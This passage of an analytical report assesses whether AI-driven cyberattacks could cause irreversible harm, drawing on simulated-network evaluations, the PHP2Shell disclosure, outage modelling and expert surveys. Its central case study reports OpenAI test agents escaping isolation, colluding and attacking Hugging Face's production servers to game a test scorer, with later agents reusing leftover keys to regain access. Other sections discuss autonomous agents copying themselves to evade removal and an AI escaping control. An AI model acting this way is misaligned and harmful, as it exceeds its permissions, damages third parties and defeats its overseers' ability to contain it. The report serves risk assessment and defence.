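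The modellers have good reasons to go beyond precedent. Victims often hide their losses, and attackers' tools change so quickly that old incidents may be a poor guide to new ones, as Eling points out. An insurer that prepared only for a repeat of 2017 could go bankrupt in the first attack that was much worse. Ruffle and colleagues wanted scenarios that were "plausible, but not probable" and that would make managers question whether business will continue as usual. They consider the exact figures less important than having managers work through how they would respond.

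Ruffle and colleagues also list more than 50 kinds of rare shock that a global company faces, including pandemics and wars, each with roughly a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If there are 50 and they are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), so it makes sense to practise for shocks that are individually unlikely. However, the 1% for the Sybil attack is a rough expert judgment, and they acknowledge that they did not determine it rigorously.

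A stress test can be useful even if the attack it describes is impossible, because a company that practises for corrupted databases will also be better prepared for a fire. Its usefulness is therefore not evidence that the attack could happen. Ruffle and colleagues assumed that an employee could corrupt half the world's business databases for more than a year without anyone noticing. If customers found the errors within a week, most would still have clean backups, and almost all of the scenario's $4.5 trillion loss would be avoided.

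## What AI systems have done in tests and in real networks

Scenario models depend on assumptions about how capable an attacker is. Researchers can measure some of an AI system's capability by letting it attack an imitation network. AI agents also broke into a real company in July 2026, and investigators have published detailed accounts of what the agents did.

### Simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built an imitation company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude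 Opus 4.6.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more about a quarter of the time. There is better evidence from Cooling Tower, a simulated company with industrial equipment, which the earlier version never finished and the later one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

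AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Both models solve nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's test set, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the set is now too easy to show their limits.

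#### What the simulations leave out

AISI's simulated networks had no security staff or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave the models initial access. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside.

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose a model would take over an undefended network with probability *P*, and defenders have a chance *d* of catching and expelling it at each of the 32 steps. Its chance of success is then

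*P* × (1 − *d*)³².

If *P* is 60%, as it is for the later Mythos Preview, the model succeeds about 12% of the time when *d* is 5% and 43% of the time when *d* is 1%. Even at the 12% rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 similar companies would take over about 120 of them.

The simulation ends when the model controls the network. It doesn't test whether the model could find and destroy the backups, or how long the victim would need to rebuild, so it provides little evidence about whether the damage would be reversible.

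OpenAI's Critical rating also measures the ability to break in, not the size of the damage. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite giving it this rating, but limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

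If OpenAI is right, Astra can break into well-protected targets, since the definition specifies them. AISI's tests could not establish whether Mythos Preview can do this. But OpenAI is judging its own product, and even if Astra has this ability, it has not necessarily used it outside a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test in July 2026. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

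Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

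According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

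Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Many other companies build on those files, so a malicious change to a popular model could have spread to them, as NotPetya spread through M.E.Doc's updates.

Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, nearly three a minute. Most of the actions failed, and the agents ran potentially destructive cloud commands only as trials that changed nothing, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

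The known damage was therefore the exposure of private data and the cleanup work. The agents could probably have done much more damage by destroying data, as the attackers at Stryker and Beget did with similar access.

#### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the test answers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks their main goal was to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to generate correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. As METR understands it, the agents attacked a company to get around a check that OpenAI had never built.

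METR's account is probably closer to the truth because METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, these records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

#### How long containment took

OpenAI's report gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but staff let the test continue |
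| 4 July | Agents overload an internal software server until it fails |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the main model involved |

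OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its servers when the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys.

OpenAI, which owned the agents, took longer. It started containing them 12 days after they reached the internet and shut down the last version of the model nine days after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

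Stopping the original agents would not have ended the intrusion. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Colonial Pipeline was similarly uncertain whether intruders could return after its ransomware attack.

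### PHP2Shell and October 2026

The events of October 2026 caused far more alarm than the attack on Hugging Face. They centred on PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known. In mid-August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Google-owned Wiz used AI models to find two serious flaws in PHP, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run programs on a website's server without a password.

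With AI models, both defenders and attackers could use a weakness that experts had long suspected. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that someone had raised the possibility of an attack in 2004 but nobody had made one work. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years and did not consider it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

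#### From 17 to 22 October

On 17 October, one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell, four days before its public disclosure. Nobody has explained how the attacker knew about it. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That could still be true, because the researchers had known about the flaws since August and someone may have leaked the details.

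Also on 17 October, a researcher reported weak private keys at eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates for websites. Anyone who worked out such a key could impersonate a legitimate site. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that eight authority keys were affected, all were blocked the same day, and no misuse was confirmed. The potential harm was large because one authority certifies many websites. Blocking an authority's keys can also cut off honest customers until they get new certificates.

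On 20 October Calif accidentally published a video of a working PHP2Shell attack. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released its patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the patches immediately or take their servers offline.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Hindustan Times. The count later reached millions.

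Many organisations took their sites offline as a precaution, including Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026). These shutdowns, which Scribner describes as brief, were themselves a small digital harm. The defenders chose to cause it, as Colonial Pipeline did when it shut down its own fuel pipeline. If no patch had been available, the owners would have faced a harder choice between staying offline and risking an intrusion.

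#### What attackers achieved

For several days after the disclosure, nobody could confirm a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Sophos reported a breach but withdrew the report after finding only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, said attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government's systems, but later said it could not confirm that they had used this flaw. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* describes millions of attempts but no confirmed success by 23 October.

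On 26 October, the security firm Dream reported the first confirmed victims. Intruders had broken into 24 firewalls and one management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They had scanned about 19,000 firewalls and chosen 240 as targets, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. The 24 breached firewalls were a tenth of the targets and about one in 800 of the firewalls scanned.

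The intruders stole passwords, private keys and lists of users. Dream also found AI tools on the intruders' machines, but it has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, according to Hacktron. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that each break-in took less than 15 minutes and that Dream thinks the intruders still had access.

Two weeks after the patches came out, Kaspersky, a security company, had found no large-scale compromise, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Millions of attempts led to only 25 known victims, partly because PHP servers vary. An exploit has to match the exact version, settings and application, so one that works on one server usually fails on the next.

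AI may weaken this protection. Hacktron found that the most advanced models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, though the freely downloadable models it tested could not. Suppose an attacker wants to cover 1,000 different configurations and each takes five hours. A person working eight hours a day would need 625 working days. If 700 agents, the number that attacked Hugging Face, worked in parallel, they would need about seven hours. However, the attacker would need access to an advanced model, and its provider might notice and block the attacker.

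### ConnectWise, ARTEX and a 14-minute attack

PHP2Shell was one of the events that led security experts to call the month "Black October". According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft warned that a Chinese group it calls Storm-0940 was using AI to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, involving a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise. A backup provider is an attractive target because an intruder might reach many companies' backups at once, as happened at Beget. The article mentions no destroyed backups and does not give the number of successful attacks.

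In the same weeks, hackers used AI agents against 16 Korean banks and investment companies, and the State Bank of India warned of a leak of almost 4,000 customer records. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the moment to March 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns, and wondered whether "internet lockdowns" were a couple of months away. A month later, none had happened. One day after the PHP announcement, Scribner wrote that many organisations had avoided "massive real-world harm", but it was too early to be sure.

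On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program for authorized security testing that criminals had used to automate several stages of an intrusion. Three days later Google reported that attackers were using such tools in live intrusions with little human involvement. Business Standard, which covered both warnings, does not connect ARTEX with Storm-0940 or ConnectWise. The warnings are good evidence that criminals have adopted automated tools, but they include no estimate of the losses.

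India's computer emergency team described a campaign in which attackers used AI tools to steal through unauthorized transfers. It said the tools had cut the time between breaking in and causing harm from days to a few hours. Some firms fell victim despite having taken protective measures.

David Kennedy, a security consultant who used to work for the NSA, told CNN that a group of AI agents got past a customer's two-factor authentication, stole data and encrypted the company's entire file system in 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later. According to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, Kennedy did not name the customer and nobody has independently verified his account.

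NotPetya, which used no AI, did most of its damage at Maersk within seven minutes in 2017, so 14 minutes would not be a record even if Kennedy is right. But the agents would also have found their own way through the company's defences in that time, which would be new. Kennedy does not say whether the company had backups or how quickly it recovered, and these matter more to the size of the loss than the speed of the attack.

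### AI in defence and patching

Defenders have also used AI to respond faster. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through its alarm system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from false ones. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

This could shorten one of the slowest parts of recovery, working out where the intruder has been. But it only works if the logs survive, and the British Library's attackers destroyed much of the evidence.

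Hugging Face also found that commercial AI models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, which they ran on their own machines. A company without the equipment or skill to do this during an attack would have investigated more slowly.

AI can also find flaws before attackers use them. According to Sundararajan, Anthropic announced on 22 October that it had checked more than 100 open-source software libraries and found errors that had gone unnoticed for years. It used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. She cautions that such a proof depends on its assumptions, so it cannot guarantee that a program has no security flaws.

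Finding a flaw protects no one until someone writes a patch and server owners install it. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, Tom's Hardware reports. Installing patches takes even longer than writing them. Censys, a company that scans the internet, has counted the servers that remained vulnerable to PHP2Shell, and Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of over 50 million servers still had no patch.

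| Date in 2026 | Still vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | 34.4 million | Root.cz |
| about 27 October | 32.5 million | Cybernews |
| early November | about 29 million | @IT |
| 19 November | more than 25 million | Cybernews |

The number fell by about 16% in the 11 days to 3 November, a rate at which it would halve in about six weeks. The later figure suggests that patching then became even slower. Censys probably overstates the danger somewhat, because some suppliers fix PHP without changing the version number that its scans read. But it leaves out more than 60 million PHP services that do not reveal their version.

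Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts in less than an hour, while most servers were still unpatched after four weeks. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same kind of delay in 2017. AI could help administrators test and install updates, but many of these servers run old software that nobody maintains, and some railway and energy systems cannot stop for an update whenever a new flaw appears.

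### No loss on NotPetya's scale

As of 20 November 2026, nobody had publicly traced a loss on the scale of NotPetya's to an AI system. NotPetya's six biggest known corporate victims lost about $2.3 billion. To match that, losses from the 25 servers that Dream identified would have to average $92 million per server.

But these incidents are recent, and some of the damage may not be public yet. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. The hackers who wiped Kyivstar's systems had already been inside its network for months. If the PHP2Shell intruders still have access to some of the networks they entered, they could do something similar.

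The intruders of 2026 also had little reason to destroy anything. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise a test score, the attackers in India wanted money, and those who broke into the firewalls seem to have wanted passwords and lasting access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI is changing the speed, scale and cost of attacks but not their basic nature, which fits what has happened so far. But lower costs could matter a great deal if they give the means to people who want to cause as much damage as possible.

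## Arguments and expert forecasts about an AI attack that prevents recovery

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI system kept its victims from recovering. The evidence on whether one could is therefore limited to arguments and expert judgement, which are weaker than a case history because an argument can fail at a step nobody has tested. Past attacks cannot settle the question either, since AI might remove the limits that allowed victims to recover.

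### Why AI might break the historical pattern

The reversibility thesis fits attacks in which the attacker struck and then mostly did not interfere with repairs. The victims also had some unaffected systems to work with, such as Maersk's Linux servers.

AI could make it affordable to attack many kinds of system at once. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel alone. An attacker who spent a year collecting flaws in Windows, Linux, routers and phones, then used them all on the same day, could leave victims with very little that still worked. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that failures caused by AI agents could spread across infrastructure faster than people can respond. But the attacker in its scenario is a short-staffed criminal who wants money. Such criminals usually want their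 victims to be able to recover after paying, so the argument bears more on how fast the damage could spread than on whether it would be permanent.

An AI attacker might also come back after each repair. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, discuss AI agents that states build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They found no public evidence that any state has used a fully autonomous one. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives a state power over its enemies. An agent that escaped its owner's control could copy itself to machines around the world, and might return from another country after defenders had cleaned their own country's networks. Dubber and Lazar warn that defenders could never be sure they had found every copy,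 and that removing them all might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

The attacker could also target the means of recovery. Beget lost the records that linked backups to customers, Rogers' engineers lost the use of their own phones, and Facebook's engineers lost the use of their repair tools. Two of these cases were accidents, and no company had all three problems. An attacker who planned ahead could try to cause all three at once.

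Human responders would also be scarce. Maersk had to bring in outside engineers to rebuild, and it would have struggled to find them if thousands of other companies had needed them too. Training more engineers takes years, whereas another copy of an AI agent can be started in minutes if there is a computer to run it on.

### How repeated attacks could keep systems down

A simple model shows why an attacker who keeps coming back could be worse than one who strikes hard once. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are not estimates. Suppose every system is either working or down. Attackers knock out working systems at a rate *a*, and engineers restore broken ones at a rate *m*. In the long run, the share of systems that are down is

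*a* / (*a* + *m*).

If engineers take ten days on average to restore a system, *m* is 1/10 per day. If attackers hit each working system every 30 days on average, *a* is 1/30. In the long run, a quarter of all systems are down at any time. If the first attack takes down every system, the share that is down falls to about 30% within three weeks and then levels off at 25%.

| Average time to restore | New hit every 10 days | New hit every 30 days | New hit every year |
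|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 17% down | 6% down | 0.5% down |
| 10 days | 50% down | 25% down | 3% down |
| 60 days | 86% down | 67% down | 14% down |

The share depends only on the ratio of the repair time to the time between hits. Halving the repair time from ten days to five lowers the share from 25% to 14%, and so does doubling the time between hits from 30 days to 60.

The formula assumes there are always enough engineers. Suppose there are 100,000 systems. With 25,000 down, attackers hit 2,500 of the other 75,000 every day, so engineers have to finish 2,500 repairs a day to keep up. If they can finish only 2,000, the queue grows until 40,000 systems are down. A 20% shortage of engineers therefore raises the share of systems that are down from 25% to 40%.

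The formula also assumes that the attackers never run out of ways in, which favours them. If engineers fix the flaw in each system they restore and the attackers find no new one, each system goes down only once and the share eventually falls to zero. AI would help attackers most by finding new flaws as fast as defenders fix old ones.

Every outage in this model is temporary. Each system works for 30 days out of every 40 on average, which some offices could tolerate but a hospital probably could not. Repeated hits can still cause permanent data loss if some victims have no safe copy. If 5% of victims permanently lost their data each time, then with about nine hits a year (365 / 40), 37% would have lost it by the end of the year (1 − 0.95⁹).

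### What defenders could do

Offline copies are the best protection against that kind of loss. No intruder can use a network to reach a disk in a safe, and it is hard to see how greater intelligence would change this. An AI attacker would have to corrupt the data before anyone copied it and stay hidden until the last clean copy expired. It could also persuade someone with access to destroy the disk, but then the attack would no longer be purely digital.

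Working by hand can keep people alive while engineers rebuild. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls for water and energy systems, paper copies of critical records, and recovery plans that people can follow without a network. They add that this advice is old and many operators have ignored it, partly because of the cost. Ukraine's electricity companies restored power by hand in 2015, but few of the European hospital buyers in the earlier survey were confident that their hospitals could last three days without their main patient records.

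An AI attacker would need a separate exploit for each kind of system, so variety among systems would still slow it down, though less than it slows a human attacker. Defenders with similar AI models may also find and fix the flaws that an attacker is saving for one big attack.

Defenders can automate as well. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that AI will make attacks faster and cheaper, but that organisations that adapt will force attackers back into "higher-cost, lower-success paths". The paper acknowledges that public reports may understate what attackers can already do.

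Automated defence also gives attackers a new target. They might plant false information in a defensive agent's memory, and the agent could keep acting on it after they had gone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against AI agents, counted 452 safeguards, of which only 2 were for recovery and 14 for correcting the damage. Defenders who depend on AI agents may therefore know much less about repairing those agents than about protecting them.

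People can recover without removing every hidden copy, so Dubber and Lazar's point about such copies is less worrying than it sounds. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later. By then it did little harm, because most computers no longer had the flaw it used. Unlike Conficker, an AI agent could look for new flaws, but defenders would still only need to keep it out of the systems that matter.

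#### The attacker's own power supply

An AI attacker needs electricity and computers too. If it shut down the power grid everywhere, it would soon shut itself down, since many data centres have generator fuel for only a day or so. Someone also has to replace broken parts. To stop people from recovering for years, an attacker would have to either leave much of the infrastructure running or have machines that could maintain it without people.

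Dubber and Lazar think that an agent could get around part of this problem by spreading its work across many ordinary computers. Slow connections between those computers would slow the agent down, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. Spreading out the work would make the agent harder to find, but it would still need a working network and power.

An AI's need for electricity is a good reason to doubt that it could permanently shut down the whole world by digital means alone, but this need offers much less protection to a single country. An attacker with data centres in one country can black out another without harming itself. It can also leave behind simple malware that needs no AI to run. NotPetya was only a few hundred kilobytes, according to Dubber and Lazar.

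### What it would cost to disconnect

Several of these defences work only if people can disconnect their systems. Staff who run a water plant by hand have to cut it off from the network first, or the intruder may keep overriding them. Engineers who restore an offline copy have to keep the rebuilt machines disconnected from infected ones. To cut off an AI attacker's computing power, someone has to know which data centres it is using and have the authority to switch them off. Varied systems and automated defence don't depend on disconnection in the same way.

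Disconnection can be expensive but manageable for one company, as it was when Colonial Pipeline stopped its fuel line for six days. Disconnecting the whole world would be far harder. Vermeer (2025) studied this for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He asked what the United States could do at short notice if an AI system had escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity.

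Vermeer concluded that nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet in time. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as private links and satellites. The spare routes that keep the internet running after an accident would also keep it running for the AI. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be more practical, but a capable AI could find ways around the disruption.

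Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run on the network. Vermeer expects "massive economic harm" but gives no figure. By the formula in the section on scenario models, a 30-day shutdown that stopped a quarter of world output would cost about $1.35 trillion, even if people later made up half of the lost output ($0.36 trillion × 0.25 × 30 × 0.5). That loss, caused by the defenders themselves, would be well above OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

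Vermeer also considered nuclear explosions in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. He estimated that it could take about 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land. The explosions might wreck the power grids that people need without damaging computers inside well-shielded buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. He thinks this option is probably not viable. His third option, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, is speculative, and those programs might escape control too.

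These conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread everywhere. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when people know where the AI is. He also assumed that the AI could survive without human maintenance, which removes one of the main limits on an attacker.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases in which it is impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that people can prepare for the impossible cases only by investing in resilience, so that an AI can attack fewer systems. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's study, so the two opinions are not completely independent.

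### How a recoverable outage could have irreversible results

Engineers might restore every system after an attack but be unable to undo harm from the outage. For example, people could die because a hospital had no computers, even without a physical attack. A much larger irreversible loss would probably have to come from a war or a change in who holds power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers how an accident or attack could lead to human extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. For any of these to happen, the harm has to spread widely, and attempts to stop it and then to recover from it have to fail. Each step needs its own evidence. For instance, financial collapse or a communications failure does not imply extinction, because people live in many different places and some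 could adapt. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

#### War

A country that suffers a large cyberattack may retaliate against the wrong enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with 11 to 14 people each time. The participants, who included researchers and current and former American officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

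The players wanted different responses depending on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop the AI from spreading. They did not think the United States could do both. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive responses, which is worrying because an AI that kept coming back would create that uncertainty.

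Identifying the attacker could plausibly take a week. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though it had the agents' records.

The exercise is much better evidence of how officials might reason than of how likely a war would be. Its scenario also began with physical follow-through, as the attackers had already taken over vehicles, drones and other machines and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An attack that only altered data might provoke a milder response. If a government did respond to such an attack with weapons, physical follow-through would begin at that point, and those weapons would cause most of the deaths.

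Dubber and Lazar describe how the conflict could escalate without any decision by officials. A state might build an AI agent to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the network. They think this would appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Such an agent might mistake a long accidental outage for an attack. If it retaliated only against data, the harm would still be purely digital, at least until the other side responded.

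#### A transfer of power

An outage might also give someone a chance to take over a government. If payments, broadcasting and the government's own communications all failed, whoever still had a working network would have a large advantage. But a group that seizes power this way usually needs police or soldiers to keep it, and once they use force, the harm is no longer purely digital. A government could also keep its emergency powers after the systems came back, without damaging anything.

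Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower process that needs no disaster. People hand over important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their influence, and finally lose any realistic way to get it back. A cyberattack could speed this up if a government decided that only AI could defend its networks and gave it control over them. The handover could be reversed as long as people could still overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that rely on it.

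Of these possibilities, a transfer of authority comes closest to an irreversible catastrophe without physical follow-through. It also has the least supporting evidence. Nobody has shown how people would lose the ability to switch to another system while they still controlled the buildings and the power supply.

#### Hired or deceived people

An AI system that can send messages and money can get people to do things it cannot do itself. One participant in the expert survey below gave a 5% chance of severe harm from fraud and manipulation, imagining that someone with access to critical infrastructure might act for an intruder. The attack is still purely digital if that person only hands over a password, but not if they burn the backup tapes or damage a generator.

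People could remove most of the physical limits on a digital attacker. For example, a few bribed employees could destroy a company's offline backups. An attacker would need to bribe many more people to do this across a whole country, and any of them might go to the police.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

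For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% interval) | With precautions |
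|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |

The 21% covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and the published figure can't be broken down by type. The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts, not how likely that opinion is to be right.

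The financial threshold also caused some confusion. One participant argued that cyberattacks had already passed the catastrophic level because they cost more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading, many ordinary crimes would together count as a catastrophe even if every victim recovered. Most experts cannot have read the question this way, or the average would have been close to 100%, but a few such answers could have raised it noticeably.

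The same participant thought that large attacks by AI agents would happen and that defenders probably could not stop them all, but that the attacks were "likely recoverable if we prepare". The participant compared them to earthquakes, which people in some regions expect and build for. This is one anonymous person's view, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask the whole panel whether people could recover from each kind of harm, so it is unknown how many others agreed.

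Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than most. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably concerned about it already, and of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed it. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good record of forecasting. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were forecasting a much worse catastrophe, one that killed at least 800 million people. The Delphi study ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI gave any model a Critical rating, and its experts might give different answers today.

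#### The insurers' survey

CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, and the reinsurer Munich Re asked 93 cybersecurity experts how bad a malware outbreak could be in extreme but possible cases. According to ASIS's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*, many of the experts would not be surprised by another WannaCry or NotPetya. They would be surprised if malware infected 10% of the world's computer systems and shocked if it infected 25%, but they considered both possible. They expected a large outbreak to take up to a week to reach 5% of systems, but thought 12 hours was possible in an extreme case.

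A 25% infection would require far more repair work than any past incident. The 8.5 million machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage were less than 1% of all Windows devices, so 25% would be more than 200 million. At two hours each, repairing them in ten days would take about 5 million people. However, the experts were judging how far malware could spread, and malware doesn't necessarily destroy the machines it infects.

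The experts rated updating software, dividing networks into separate sections, and keeping current backups as the most useful precautions. They thought good security could make an organisation 50% to 80% less likely to be affected. By that estimate, malware that hit 25% of unprepared organisations would hit 5% to 12.5% of well-prepared ones.

They also considered the loss of a company's most important cloud provider. They thought an outage of a few hours to a few days was plausible and a longer one unlikely. They estimated that one day would cost the customer about 1% of its annual revenue, or nearly four days of sales. Half of them thought five days would cost at least seven times as much as one. If that is right, each extra day of an outage does more damage than the one before, and an attacker who doubled the repair time would more than double the loss.
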